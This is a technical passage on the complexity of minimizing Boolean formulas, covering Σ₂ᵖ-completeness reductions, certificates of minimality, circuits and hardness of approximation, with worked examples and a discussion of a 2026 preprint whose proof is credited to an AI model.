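The problem has the ∃∀ pattern, since it is to decide whether there are k formulas such that every input makes at least one of them true. Umans proved in 1999 that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Schaefer and Umans note that it remains so when all but one of the formulas are single literals. Such an instance consists of a DNF D₀ and the literals x̄₁, …, x̄ₙ. Every cover must include D₀, because none of the literals is true when all the x variables are 1. The problem is therefore to decide whether there is a set I of at most k indices for which the OR of D₀ and the literals x̄ᵢ with i in I is always true.

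This restricted problem is Shortest Implicant Core in another form. The OR is always true exactly when D₀ is true on every input where all the xᵢ with i in I are 1, which means that the AND of those xᵢ is an implicant of D₀. The earlier reduction for Shortest Implicant Core therefore proves that this problem is hard too. Some terms in that reduction have more than three literals, but neither proof below depends on the limit of three.

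### Making some variables cost more than others

Both proofs control the shape of small formulas by giving variables different weights. If x has weight w, each occurrence of x or x̄ adds w to the *weighted size* of a formula. In MEE, every occurrence counts as 1, but one can imitate the weights by replacing x everywhere with an AND of w new variables. For instance, if x has weight 3, x becomes x′x″x‴ and x̄ becomes x̄′ ∨ x̄″ ∨ x̄‴.

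This replacement works because the smallest size of a formula equivalent to the expanded formula equals the smallest weighted size of a formula equivalent to the original. One direction is easy, because expanding a formula with the smallest weighted size gives a formula whose ordinary size is that weighted size.

For the other half, let G be a smallest formula equivalent to the expanded one. For each original variable x, keep the copy of x that occurs least often in G and set the others to 1. The AND of the copies then has the same value as the remaining copy, so what is left of G is a formula for the original function. If the remaining copy occurs t times, the w copies together occur at least wt times in G, and the remaining copy contributes wt to the weighted size of the new formula. So G is at least as large as the weighted size of some formula for the original function.

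The weights have to be polynomial in the size of the instance, since the reduction must write out all the copies.

### The reduction with oracle calls

Buchfuhrer and Umans (2008), in *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization*, proved that MEE is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under Turing reductions. They start from the restricted covering problem and consider the formula

D ∨ [z ∧ (x̄₁ ∨ … ∨ x̄ₙ)],

where z is a new variable and D is almost the same as D₀. When z = 0, the formula is equivalent to D. When z = 1, it is the OR of all the sets. If the literals x̄ᵢ with i in I are enough for a cover, one can delete the other x̄ literals without changing the function.

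If D were D₀, the whole formula would be equivalent to D₀ ∨ z, because the OR of D₀ and the x̄ literals is always true. The size of D₀ ∨ z is unrelated to the size of the smallest cover. Buchfuhrer and Umans therefore make D false on the input where every variable is 1. They let N be the OR of all the negated variables and multiply out D₀ ∧ N into a DNF to get D. A cover then has to include every input except the all-ones input.

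The next step is to give z a weight so large that a formula within the threshold can contain it only once. A small formula is meant to have the form A ∨ (z ∧ B), where neither A nor B contains z. Setting z to 0 leaves only A, so A must be a complete formula for D. Setting z to 1 leaves A ∨ B, so B must be true on every input where D is false, except the all-ones input. The size of the smallest possible B then determines the size of the smallest cover.

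Choosing a threshold, however, requires knowing how small A can be. D is an arbitrary DNF, and finding the size of its smallest equivalent formula is the problem under study. Buchfuhrer and Umans find this size, u, by asking an oracle for MEE. They use binary search, first asking whether D has an equivalent formula of at most half its size, and then halving the remaining range with each question. If D has size 1,000, this takes about ten questions. They then solve the covering problem with one final question, about a formula built using u.

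One can also ask all the questions in one round. Since u has only polynomially many possible values, one can ask whether D has an equivalent of each size, ask the final question for every possible u, and then ignore the answers to the final question for the wrong values of u.

The full construction also needs extra variables y₁, …, yₛ, where s = u + n. The formula becomes

D ∨ [z ∧ (x̄₁ ∨ … ∨ x̄ₙ ∨ ȳ₁ ∨ … ∨ ȳₛ)].

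The x and y variables have weight 1, and z has weight 2u + k + n + 1. Any other variables in D have weight n + 1, and u is the smallest weighted size of a formula for D. If there is a cover with k literals, the intended small formula has these parts:

| Part | Weighted size |
|---|---|
| A smallest formula for D | u |
| One occurrence of z | 2u + k + n + 1 |
| The x̄ literals in the cover | k |
| The ȳ literals | u + n |
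| Total | 4u + 2k + 2n + 1 |

This total equals the threshold. Two occurrences of z would have size 4u + 2k + 2n + 2, which is one more than the threshold. Because the other variables of D have weight n + 1, using even one of them in B to cover inputs would add more to the size than using all n of the x̄ literals. So if every cover needs at least k + 1 of the x̄ literals, a formula of the intended shape is larger than the threshold.

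The y variables prevent a formula from using the same copy of N for both D and the covering part. Without them, the whole formula would be equivalent to N ∧ (D₀ ∨ z). If N ∧ D₀ is a smallest formula for D, this is larger by only one literal, z, whatever the size of the smallest cover. With the y variables, N would have to include the ȳ literals to work for the covering part. But then N ∧ D₀ would no longer be equivalent to D, because it would be true when all the variables of D are 1 and some y is 0, where D is false.

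To finish the proof, one has to show that a smallest formula can always be put into the intended shape. We can think of a formula as alternating levels, with an OR on the outside, ANDs at the second level, ORs at the third and so on. In the intended shape, z is directly under a second-level AND. There are four other places where it could be:

- **Directly under the outer OR.** The formula would be true whenever z = 1, but it has to be false on the all-ones input.
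- **Under an AND deeper than the second level.** Call this AND z ∧ A. If it is false on the all-ones input, it is true only where the whole formula is true, so one can move it to the outer OR. If it is true on the all-ones input, one can replace it with z alone. The function stays the same and the formula gets smaller, which is impossible because it was already a smallest one.
- **Under an OR deeper than the third level.** The same argument applies to the AND above this OR. One can move it out to the second level, which leaves the next case.
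- **Under an OR at the third level.** The formula has the shape B ∨ [A ∧ (z ∨ C)]. If C is false on the all-ones input, one can move C to the outer OR, and z is then in the intended place. If C is true on that input, C has to contain every y variable, and so do A and B between them. Together with z, this costs at least 4u + 3n + k + 1, which is above the threshold because k is less than n.

In the last case, C must contain every y variable. When a single y in the all-ones input is changed to 0, D stays false because it does not contain that y, so the value of the whole formula now depends on z. If C were still true, z would have no effect, because z occurs only next to C. So C must change from true to false. A and B must contain every y variable because, when z = 1, A ∨ B has to be false on the all-ones input and true everywhere else.

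The constructed formula has only three levels, and none of these steps adds a level, so the proof works for every fixed depth of three or more, as well as for unbounded depth. The proof relies on little more than the fact that a formula must contain every variable on which its function depends. According to Buchfuhrer, researchers had proposed depth three as a challenge that might require the techniques for proving strong lower bounds on shallow circuits.

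A further complication for fixed depth d is that the smallest formula might have an AND on the outside instead of an OR. Buchfuhrer and Umans first prove that the version of the problem that requires an outer OR is no harder than the general one. This is immediate if an outer AND never gives a smaller formula. If it does for some function, then an outer OR gives a strictly smaller formula for the negation of that function. Joining many copies of this negated function to the instance with ORs, each copy on its own variables, makes any formula with an outer AND too large.

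Buchfuhrer also adapted the method to three-level formulas that consist of an OR of ANDs of parities, which circuit designers use because they can be much smaller than DNFs. A single heavy z does not work there, because the one AND containing it would have to compute the covering part alone, and an AND of parities cannot compute even ā ∨ b̄. That function is true on three of the four inputs, whereas an AND of parities of a and b is true on none, one, two or all four. Buchfuhrer therefore made z so light that all its occurrences together weigh less than any other variable, and again obtained completeness under Turing reductions.

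### A threshold that needs no oracle

In 2008, Schaefer and Umans listed completeness under many-one reductions as open, both for MEE and for its fixed-depth versions. In a preprint dated 25 October 2026, Jaakkola gives a many-one reduction from Succinct Set Cover to MEE. It follows the plan of Buchfuhrer and Umans, but without the oracle calls.

Take an instance θ₁, …, θₙ with a number k. We may assume that each θᵢ is satisfiable and that k is at least 1 and less than n, so n is at least 2. Introduce new variables p₁, …, pₙ, q and r, and define

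- η = p̄₁ ∨ … ∨ p̄ₙ
- τ = p₁θ₁ ∨ … ∨ pₙθₙ
- δ = η ∧ τ

The formula in the MEE instance is

φ = δ ∨ (r ∧ (q̄ ∨ η)).

Here δ corresponds to D, and r to z. The formula contains η twice, once inside δ and once after r. A cover shortens the second copy.

The variable q serves the same purpose as the y variables did before. Without it, φ would be δ ∨ (r ∧ η), which is equivalent to η ∧ (τ ∨ r). This formula contains η only once, and its size does not depend on the smallest cover. With q, φ can be true when η is false (if r = 1 and q = 0), so η no longer factors out.

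Now for the weights. Let b be the total size of θ₁, …, θₙ, and let

W = b + 1 and M = (3n + 1)W.

The variables in the θᵢ have weight 1, each pᵢ has weight W, and q and r each have weight M. The threshold is

K = 2M + (2n + k)W + b.

With these weights, the reduction needs no oracle. As with D, nobody knows how to compute the size of the smallest formula for δ efficiently. But every formula for δ has to contain each pᵢ both with and without negation, as we will see, so its size is at least 2nW. The formula η ∧ τ has size 2nW + b. The unknown part is therefore at most b, which is less than the weight of a single p variable, so a smaller formula for δ cannot make up for one more p variable after r. In the earlier construction, each additional set in the cover added only 1 to the size, so setting the threshold required the exact value of u.

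For the example θ₁ = a, θ₂ = ā and θ₃ = c, we have n = 3 and b = 3, so W = 4 and M = 40. The formula is

φ = [(p̄₁ ∨ p̄₂ ∨ p̄₃) ∧ (p₁a ∨ p₂ā ∨ p₃c)] ∨ [r ∧ (q̄ ∨ p̄₁ ∨ p̄₂ ∨ p̄₃)].

Since θ₁ and θ₂ form a cover, one can delete the last p̄₃:

| Part | In φ | After deleting the last p̄₃ |
|---|---|---|
| q̄ and r | 80 | 80 |
| p variables in δ | 24 | 24 |
| a, ā and c | 3 | 3 |
| p variables after r | 12 | 8 |
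| Total | 119 | 115 |

For k = 2, the threshold is K = 80 + 8 × 4 + 3 = 115, so the smaller formula just meets it. For k = 1, the threshold is 111, and the proof below shows that no equivalent formula can meet it, because no single θᵢ is always true. Replacing each weighted variable with copies gives the formula in the actual MEE instance, with 94 variables and 119 variable occurrences.

### A cover gives a smaller formula

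Let I be a set of at most k indices such that the OR of the θᵢ with i in I is always true. Let ψ be the same as φ, except that after r it keeps only the literals p̄ᵢ with i in I. In the weighted size of ψ, δ contributes 2nW + b, q and r together contribute 2M, and the remaining p̄ literals contribute at most kW, for a total of at most K.

ψ is false wherever φ is false, because all we have done is delete literals from an OR. Now take any input on which φ is true. If δ is true, so is ψ. If δ is false, then r must be 1. If q = 0, ψ is true. If q = 1, then η must be true. Since δ = η ∧ τ is false, τ must be false, and so pᵢθᵢ is false for every i. But the chosen θᵢ cover every input, so at least one of them is true. For that i, pᵢ must be 0, which makes p̄ᵢ true and therefore ψ true. So ψ and φ are equivalent.

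If the chosen θᵢ do not cover every input, ψ is not equivalent to φ. Take an input on which all the chosen θᵢ are false. Set pᵢ = 1 for the chosen indices, pᵢ = 0 for the others, and q = r = 1. Since at least one index was not chosen, η is true and so is φ. But τ is false, because in each of its terms either θᵢ is false or pᵢ = 0. All the p̄ literals that ψ keeps after r are also false, so ψ is false.

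In the example, deleting the last p̄₂ instead of the last p̄₃ also gives a formula of weighted size 115, but that formula is not equivalent to φ. When a = c = 0, θ₁ and θ₃ are both false. If also p₁ = p₃ = q = r = 1 and p₂ = 0, then φ is true and the new formula is false.

Checking a proposed formula of this kind therefore requires checking that the disjunction of the chosen θᵢ is always true, which is coNP-hard even when only one θᵢ is chosen. Given any satisfiable DNF F with at most three literals per term, let θ₁ = F, θ₂ = t and θ₃ = t̄, where t is a new variable. The formula that keeps only p̄₁ after r is then equivalent to φ exactly when F is always true.

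### A small enough formula gives a cover

For the other direction, let ψ be any formula of weighted size at most K that is equivalent to φ. It need not resemble φ. As before, we may assume that negations apply only to variables.

We first show that ψ contains q and r exactly once each. If every p is 1, then η and δ are false, and φ reduces to r ∧ q̄. By the earlier argument about signs, ψ must contain r without negation and q with negation. Since k < n and b < W, we have K < 2M + 3nW < 3M, so ψ cannot contain a third occurrence of q or r.

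Next, we show that ψ can be rewritten as α ∨ (r ∧ β) without increasing its weighted size, where neither α nor β contains r. In the tree of ψ, another subformula joins at each gate on the path from the only r to the root. Let α be the OR of the subformulas that join at OR gates, and let β be the AND of those that join at AND gates. (If none join at OR gates, α is the constant "false"; if none join at AND gates, β is the constant "true".) Every variable occurrence in ψ except r is in exactly one of these subformulas, so α ∨ (r ∧ β) has the same weighted size as ψ.

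For most formulas, this change would not preserve the function. If ψ is [(r ∧ σ₁) ∨ γ] ∧ σ₂, for example, the new formula is γ ∨ (r ∧ σ₁ ∧ σ₂). When γ is true and σ₂ is false, the new formula is true and the old one is false. To rule this out here, we show that δ is true whenever a subformula γ that joins at an OR gate is true.

Suppose instead that γ is true and δ is false on some input. If q is 1, we can change it to 0 without affecting δ, which does not contain q, or making γ false, because q occurs in ψ only with negation. Now δ is false and q = 0, so φ has the same value as r. But since γ is true, the OR gate that γ feeds into is true whatever the value of r. As r occurs nowhere else in ψ, changing r cannot change the value of ψ, which contradicts the equivalence of ψ and φ.

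The rewriting is therefore correct. If α is true, then some γ is true, so δ, φ and ψ are all true. If α is false, every subformula that joins at an OR gate is false, so these gates have no effect. The AND gates then combine r with all the parts of β, so ψ has the value of r ∧ β.

We can now find out what α and β compute by setting r to 0 and to 1:

- when r = 0, the formula reduces to α, so α is equivalent to δ
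- when r = 1, it reduces to α ∨ β, so δ ∨ β is equivalent to q̄ ∨ η

The second line uses the fact that η is true whenever δ is, so δ ∨ q̄ ∨ η is the same function as q̄ ∨ η.

Since α is a formula for δ, it must contain each pᵢ both with and without negation. Consider first an input that makes θᵢ true and sets all p variables except pᵢ to 0. Changing pᵢ from 0 to 1 changes δ from false to true, so pᵢ must occur without negation. Now consider an input that makes one of the other θ formulas true and sets all p variables except pᵢ to 1. Changing pᵢ from 0 to 1 makes η false and so changes δ from true to false, which means pᵢ must also occur with negation. So α contains at least 2n occurrences of p variables.

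Let J be the set of indices i for which pᵢ occurs in β. Counting q, r and the p variables gives

2M + (2n + |J|)W ≤ K = 2M + (2n + k)W + b,

where |J| is the number of indices in J. So |J|W is at most kW + b, which is less than (k + 1)W. Therefore J has at most k members.

It remains to prove that the θⱼ with j in J cover every input. Suppose they do not, and take an input on which all of them are false. Set pⱼ = 1 for every j in J, set all the other p variables to 0, and set q = 1. J has fewer than n members, so at least one p is 0 and η is true. τ is false for the same reason as in the proposed formula that failed, so δ is false. Since δ ∨ β is equivalent to q̄ ∨ η, which is true here, β must be true.

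Now we change all the p variables outside J to 1. None of them occurs in β, so β is still true. But every p is now 1 and q is 1, so q̄ ∨ η is false. This contradicts the equivalence of δ ∨ β and q̄ ∨ η. So J is a cover with at most k members, which completes the proof.

The argument also shows that 115 is the smallest possible weighted size in the example. Any equivalent formula with weighted size at most 115 yields a cover J with at most two members, and J has exactly two because no single θᵢ is a cover. In such a formula, q and r contribute at least 80 to the weighted size, the p variables in α at least 24, and those in β at least 8. In addition, α must contain a, ā and c, because δ reduces to each of these in turn when the corresponding p is 1 and the other two are 0. These three literals add at least 3, so the total is at least 115.

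### Where the proof came from and which formulas it covers

Jaakkola credits an OpenAI model, called "GPT-Sol-6.1" in the preprint, with discovering this proof. Jaakkola then used Opus 5.5 to rewrite the proof more clearly, and GPT-6 and Sonnet 5.5 to help write and edit the text. The preprint does not include the prompts or any account of how much guidance GPT-Sol-6.1 had. No review, formal verification or correction seems to have appeared. However, the proof is short enough to check by hand, and the only outside result it uses is the hardness of Succinct Set Cover.

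The theorem also settles Garey and Johnson's original version of the problem, which allows the connective "implies" as well as AND, OR and NOT. Schaefer and Umans list this version separately as open, but allowing "implies" does not change the smallest size, because "f implies g" is equivalent to "not f, or g", which has the same number of variable occurrences.

Jaakkola states the theorem only for formulas of unrestricted depth, and cites Buchfuhrer and Umans for fixed depth. But the same reduction also works for every fixed depth of six or more. Both φ and the smaller formula obtained from a cover have six alternating levels of OR and AND, and replacing the weighted variables with copies adds no levels. So if there is a cover of size k, some formula of depth six is small enough, and if there isn't, no formula of any depth is small enough. The argument does not apply to depths three, four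 and five, for which the Turing reduction still appears to be the best result.

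## What the theorems imply about flaws and certificates

Suppose someone claims that a formula C has no equivalent formula of size at most k. A flaw in this claim is a formula of size at most k that is equivalent to C. If the usual conjectures about the polynomial hierarchy hold, then when the claim is false, there is not always a short proof that a proposed flaw is equivalent to C, and when the claim is true, there is not always a short certificate that no flaw exists.

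### Proofs that a smaller formula is equivalent

Suppose that every formula that is not minimum has at least one smaller equivalent with a short proof of equivalence, meaning a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The hierarchy would then collapse to NP, for the following reasons:

1. Start with C and move to a smaller equivalent that has a short proof. If the new formula is not minimum either, do the same again. The size drops by at least one each time, so the chain reaches a minimum formula after at most as many steps as the size of C.
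2. The whole chain, with its proofs, has polynomial length. If C has any equivalent of size at most k, the last formula in the chain is one, and the chain proves it. So MEE would be in NP.
3. Every problem in Σ₂ᵖ has a many-one reduction to MEE, so Σ₂ᵖ would equal NP.
4. Σ₂ᵖ contains coNP, so NP would equal coNP. In a statement with more alternations, one could then turn the innermost "for all" into a "there is", merge it with the "there is" before it, and repeat until the statement was in NP.

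This particular collapse does not depend on the difficult completeness theorems. If F is true on every input, the chain that starts from F ends in the constant "true", so the chain is a short proof that F is always true. Having such a proof for every always-true formula would be enough to make NP equal to coNP.

A particular flaw can still have a short proof. The earlier example, xy ∨ x̄z ∨ yz, shrinks to xy ∨ x̄z in two rewriting steps. The first splits yz into xyz ∨ x̄yz. The second drops both new terms, because xy is true whenever xyz is, and x̄z is true whenever x̄yz is. The same steps work if x, y and z stand for formulas with thousands of variables. An optimizer that only applies rules like these can log its steps, and the log is a proof of equivalence. The laws of Boolean algebra can turn any formula into any equivalent one, but if NP and coNP differ, no polynomial in the size of the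 formulas bounds the length of the shortest derivations.

### Certificates that nothing smaller exists

Now suppose that every true statement of the form "C has no equivalent of size at most k" had a short certificate. We can even let the checker use an NP oracle, so that it can test equivalence in one step. The hierarchy would still collapse, this time to its second level:

1. An NP^NP procedure could guess the certificate and check it with the oracle. The set of true statements of this form would therefore be in NP^NP, which is Σ₂ᵖ.
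2. These statements are the "no" instances of MEE. Since MEE is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, deciding whether such a statement is true is Π₂ᵖ-complete.
3. Every problem in Π₂ᵖ would then be in Σ₂ᵖ, so the two classes would be equal, and all higher levels would equal them too.

The Turing reduction that Buchfuhrer and Umans published in 2008 is enough for this argument. Such a reduction makes several queries to MEE, and an NP^NP procedure could guess all the answers in advance. It would also guess a small equivalent formula for each "yes" and a certificate that none exists for each "no". It could then check these guesses with its oracle and run the reduction to the end. Because this would establish the final answer whether it is "yes" or "no", the procedure could solve the complement of any Σ₂ᵖ problem as well as the problem itself.

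The argument also limits what an optimizer can do with a perfect equivalence checker. Buchfuhrer notes that practical methods for shrinking formulas often ask whether a formula is always true, which is a coNP-hard question. If a polynomial-time algorithm could solve MEE given instant answers to such questions, a record of its run would serve as a certificate. So no such algorithm exists unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

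### Asking whether a given formula is minimum

"C is minimum" is the special case in which k is one less than the size of C. Special cases can be easier, so the hardness of the general statement does not prove that this case is hard. A test for minimality also would not obviously help with other values of k. If C has size 1,000 and the test shows that C is not minimum, we do not know whether C has an equivalent of size 500, and we have no smaller formula to test next.

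The easy proof that MEE is coNP-hard used k = 0, which is not possible here. Nor can one simply put a formula F inside a larger formula to get one that is minimum exactly when F is unsatisfiable, because an unsatisfiable F can be replaced with the constant "false", which makes the larger formula shorter. Hemaspaandra and Wechsung nevertheless proved coNP-hardness for the one version of the minimization problem that had no earlier lower bound, evidently this one. No stronger bound for general formulas seems to have appeared since.

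Therefore, if every minimum formula had a certificate checkable in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP. But coNP-hardness does not rule out certificates checkable with an NP oracle. A polynomial-time test for minimality exists exactly when P = NP. A problem set from UC Davis includes an exercise to show that P = NP gives such a test, and the proof is the same as for MEE. The converse follows from the coNP-hardness.

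### Minimum DNFs

In 2008, Buchfuhrer wrote that recognizing minimum formulas was conjectured to be Π₂ᵖ-complete, but that this had not been proved even for DNFs. A small change to the reductions given above for Umans's theorem seems to prove the DNF case. The argument appears to be unpublished, so here it is in full.

Take a statement ∃v ∀y: F(v, y), and construct φ and X as before, where X is the AND of p₁, q₁, …, pₙ, qₙ. Any part of X that is an implicant of φ has at least n literals, because it must include at least one from each pair, and one with exactly n exists if and only if the statement is true. The part consisting of the n + 1 literals p₁, q₁, p₂, …, pₙ is always an implicant, because the earlier proof that X is an implicant needs only these literals. The shortest such implicant therefore has n literals if the statement is true and n + 1 if it is false.

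Next, we construct the DNF from φ and X with only one a variable, but include choice terms only for these n + 1 literals. This DNF, G, has m tagged terms sᵢTᵢ and n + 1 choice terms, each made of one negated literal of X and aZ. As we saw, the smallest equivalent DNF has m terms plus one for each literal in the shortest part of X that is an implicant. So G has the fewest possible terms exactly when the statement is false. Deciding whether such a statement is false is Π₂ᵖ-complete, and so is deciding whether a DNF has the fewest possible terms.

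For example, let F = vy. No v makes this true for both values of y, so the statement is false. With four z variables, G is

wpq̄z₁z₂ ∨ wp̄qz₁z₃ ∨ w̄pq̄yz₁z₄ ∨ p̄aZ ∨ q̄aZ,

and no equivalent DNF has fewer than five terms. If F is vy ∨ vȳ instead, the statement is true because v = 1 works. G then has a sixth term, w̄pq̄ȳz₂z₃, and is no longer minimum, because one can delete q̄aZ.

The result also holds if we count literals. Let E be any DNF equivalent to G, with no contradictory terms.

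- For each i, some term of E is true on an input where sᵢ is true, a is 0 and exactly the z variables in Tᵢ are 1. As before, this term contains all of Tᵢ and does not contain a unnegated. It also contains every literal of sᵢ, because on inputs with these values of a and the z variables, G is true only if sᵢ is true. So E has m different terms that are at least as long as the m tagged terms.
- E must also cover the inputs on which G is true and φ is false. If a term lacks a or one of the z variables, we can set that variable to 0 without making the term false. This turns off all the choice terms, so φ must be true. The terms that cover the remaining inputs therefore contain a, all the z variables and at least one negated literal of X, which makes them at least as long as a choice term. By the earlier argument, E needs at least as many of them as there are literals in the shortest part of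 X that is an implicant.

If the statement is false, E has at least as many literals as G. If it is true, using the n choice terms for a shortest part gives a DNF with fewer literals than G.

This construction also shows how long one natural kind of certificate can get. To certify that a DNF is minimum, we could list inputs such that every smaller DNF gives the wrong output on at least one of them. A checker with an NP oracle could verify the list by asking whether some smaller DNF is correct on every listed input. Now let F(v, y) be true whenever the n-bit strings v and y differ. The statement is false because setting y = v makes F false for every v, so G is minimum.

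For each v, there is a smaller DNF that keeps all the tagged terms and uses choice terms for the n literals that encode v. It differs from G only on inputs with y = v, so the list needs a separate input for each v. This requires at least 2ⁿ inputs, although the size of G is only polynomial in n. But G has a short proof of minimality, which combines the general argument above with the observation that y = v always makes F false.

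The same change does not settle the question for general formulas. In Jaakkola's reduction, one could start with a covering problem that has a known cover of k + 1 formulas and output the corresponding formula. To be minimum, that formula would have to contain a smallest possible formula for δ. The reduction writes δ as η ∧ τ, which may be slightly larger than the minimum. That is harmless for MEE, but here, if δ could be written with even one fewer variable occurrence, the whole formula would not be minimum, whatever the size of the smallest cover.

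### Circuits that can reuse gates

The circuit version of the problem is to decide, given a circuit and a number k, whether an equivalent circuit with at most k gates exists. It is in Σ₂ᵖ for the same reason as MEE. General accounts of logic optimization often credit the 2008 paper by Buchfuhrer and Umans with proving it complete, but Buchfuhrer's thesis of the same year lists it as open. The confusion may come partly from terminology, because the thesis uses "circuit minimization" for a family of problems that includes formula minimization. The name can also refer to a problem whose input is a complete truth table, as in *Circuit minimization problem* (Kabanets and Cai, 2000).

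The theorem does apply to circuits in which each gate's output feeds at most one other gate, but these are just formulas. *Design Space Exploration as Quantified Satisfaction* (2019) uses this restricted case to show that a general circuit-generation problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. That conclusion follows if the input can impose the restriction, but it does not show that minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-hard when circuits may reuse gates freely.

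The formula proofs fail for such circuits because they control the shape of a small formula by making each use of certain variables add a lot to its size. In the example for Jaakkola's reduction, r has weight 40, so a small enough formula can contain it only once. A circuit can combine the 40 copies of r once, with 39 AND gates, and feed the result to any number of other gates without computing it again.

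The next step of the proof also fails for circuits. It uses the only path from r to the root to split the formula into α and β, but a circuit may have many paths from r to the output, and the same gate may contribute to both α and β.

Sharing also removes the saving that was supposed to reveal a cover. The formula

φ = (η ∧ τ) ∨ (r ∧ (q̄ ∨ η))

contains η twice, and a cover shortens the second copy. A circuit needs to compute η only once, and can use the result in both places. Deleting literals from the second use saves nothing, because the first use still needs all of them.

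Lower bounds that count *different* variables, rather than occurrences, do survive. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2011), in *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas*, used one to prove that minimization is coNP-hard for circuits as well as formulas. Their reduction starts with two formulas, H₁ and H₂, and asks whether they are equivalent. In a simplified form, it constructs

(H₁ ∧ H₂) ∨ [(H₁ ∨ H₂) ∧ z₁ ∧ … ∧ z_N],

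where the z variables are new. If H₁ and H₂ are equivalent, this is equivalent to H₁, so the number of gates in H₁ is enough. If they differ on some input, then fixing that input leaves the AND of all the z variables, so the output depends on all N of them. A circuit of two-input gates needs at least N − 1 gates to connect N variables, however often it reuses their outputs. Making N two larger than the number of gates in H₁ therefore separates the two cases.

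This appears to be the best known lower bound for circuits, and Jaakkola's 2026 proof concerns only formulas. It is enough for the argument about flaws, which is that NP would equal coNP if every circuit that is not minimum had a smaller equivalent with a short proof of equivalence. But it does not rule out that every true claim that a circuit has no equivalent with at most k gates has a short certificate checkable with an NP oracle.

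## How hard it is to come close to the minimum size

Finding an equivalent DNF at most ten times as large as the smallest one is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and the problem remains hard when the permitted factor grows with the length of the DNF. For any circuit, a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle can find an equivalent circuit at most roughly n times the minimum size, where n is the number of input variables.

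An algorithm approximates a minimization problem within a factor r if its solution is at most r times as large as the smallest one. To show that this is hard, one looks for a reduction that produces instances with a gap. In the definition that Dick and Umans use, an instance with gap r comes with a number k and a promise that either some solution has size at most k or every solution is larger than rk. The task is to decide which is true. An algorithm with factor r can do this, because its solution has size at most rk in the first case and more than rk in the second.

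Without an oracle, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum size to within any factor unless P = NP. As in the proof of coNP-hardness with k = 0, the algorithm would have to return a formula of size 0 for every always-true input, which would let it recognize those inputs. The problem is more interesting when the algorithm has an NP oracle and can check equivalence in one step. If the gap problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even such an algorithm cannot solve it in polynomial time unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

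Proving that exact minimization is hard does not prove that approximation is hard. In Jaakkola's reduction, for example, the formula φ has weighted size 2M + 3nW + b. The earlier count of q, r and the p variables shows that every equivalent formula has weighted size at least 2M + 2nW. With Jaakkola's values for M and W, φ is therefore at most one sixth larger than the minimum, so returning it unchanged is a good approximation. Nobody seems to have proved that approximating the minimum size of general formulas within a constant factor is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

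### Making a wrong choice expensive

The reduction to Shortest Implicant Core given earlier has the same weakness. It starts from a statement ∃v ∀y: F(v, y), and the shortest suitable implicant is only one literal longer if the statement is false than if it is true. In 1999, Umans found a way to make the difference large. Most results of this kind for NP rely on the PCP theorem, which concerns proofs that a checker can verify by reading only a few bits. Umans did not need such a theorem, as Gharibian and Hecht (2024) point out in *Hardness of approximation for ground state problems*. He used *dispersers*, which are sparse two-sided graphs in which every large set of nodes on the left is connected to most nodes on the right. *Optimization Problems in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (Umans, 2006) describes the method as using dispersers to build error-correcting codes.

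Suppose v has h bits. One way to carry out the idea uses a graph whose left side consists of all strings of 1 to h bits, which are the possible beginnings of v, and whose right side has M nodes. Each left node has b neighbors, and any K left nodes together have more than M/2 neighbors. The *code* of v is the set of all neighbors of v and of its shorter beginnings, so it has at most hb nodes.

For example, let h = 100, K = 1,000,000 and M = 100,000,000. If each left node gets 202 random neighbors, a counting argument shows that the graph almost certainly has the required property. A code then has at most 20,200 nodes, while half of the right side is 50 million nodes. A random graph with about 2¹⁰¹ left nodes is too large for the reduction to write down, so it needs a graph where a fast algorithm can compute any node's neighbors. Such graphs exist, but with somewhat worse parameters.

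Now consider a test that accepts a set S of right nodes in two cases:

- S has more than M/2 nodes
- S contains the code of some v for which F(v, y) is true for every y

If the statement is true, the test accepts some set with at most hb nodes. If it is false, the test accepts only sets with more than M/2 nodes. In the example, M/2 is more than 2,400 times hb.

The words "some v" in the second case look like another "there is" quantifier, which the test cannot afford. The disperser removes it. If S has at most M/2 nodes, fewer than K left nodes have all their neighbors in S, because any K left nodes have more than M/2 neighbors. An algorithm can therefore list every v whose code lies in S. It starts from the strings 0 and 1 and extends a string only if all of its neighbors are in S. If the list is v₁, …, vⱼ, the test accepts when

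∀y₁, …, yⱼ: F(v₁, y₁) or … or F(vⱼ, yⱼ).

Each vᵢ needs its own copy of y. If they shared a single y, the condition could hold because v₁ works for some values of y and v₂ works for the others, even though neither works for all values.

The last step is to turn the test into an instance of Shortest Implicant Core. A circuit can carry out the test for given values of S and the copies of y. Let xᵢ be 1 when the i-th right node is in S, let X be the AND of all the xᵢ, and add one variable for the output of each gate. The DNF φ has a term for every way a gate's variable can be inconsistent with the gate's inputs, and one more term that is true when the output gate's variable is 1. If some gate's variable is wrong, φ is true. Otherwise φ has the same value as the circuit. A part of X is then an implicant of φ exactly when the test accepts the corresponding set of nodes. This holds even though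 the implicant leaves the other xᵢ free, because adding nodes to an accepted set never makes the test reject it.

### Enlarging the gap by composition

The factor has to be large compared with the length of the instance, which contains up to K copies of F as well as the test. The gap may therefore be only a small power of the length. Umans enlarged the gap by composing the test with itself.

In the composed test, each of the M inputs of the outer copy is the output of an inner copy, which has its own M inputs. If the original test needs at least g ones to accept, then at least g inner copies must accept, and each needs at least g ones. The composed test therefore needs at least g² ones, and a gap of r becomes a gap of r².

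The composed test still has the required form, with all its "for all" quantifiers in front. For some values of y, an inner copy that should reject will output 1. This is harmless because an extra 1 cannot make the outer copy reject, and "for all" includes the values of y that give the right output.

If the gap is M^0.9 and the circuit has M⁵ gates, the gap is only the 0.18th power of the size. Ten levels of composition give a gap of M⁹ and a size of about M¹⁴, which raises the exponent to 0.64, and a hundred levels raise it to 0.87. How close the exponent can come to 1 depends on how short the codes are compared with M. Later dispersers by Ta-Shma, Umans and Zuckerman made the codes short enough for a factor of n^(1−ε), for every constant ε > 0, where n is the length of the instance. This is essentially the best possible, because X itself is an implicant with at most n literals.

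In quantum computing, Gharibian and Kempe (2012) later used the method for a quantum version of Succinct Set Cover in *Hardness of approximation for quantum problems*. Gharibian and Hecht apply it to properties of the lowest-energy states of physical systems.

### The factors for DNFs

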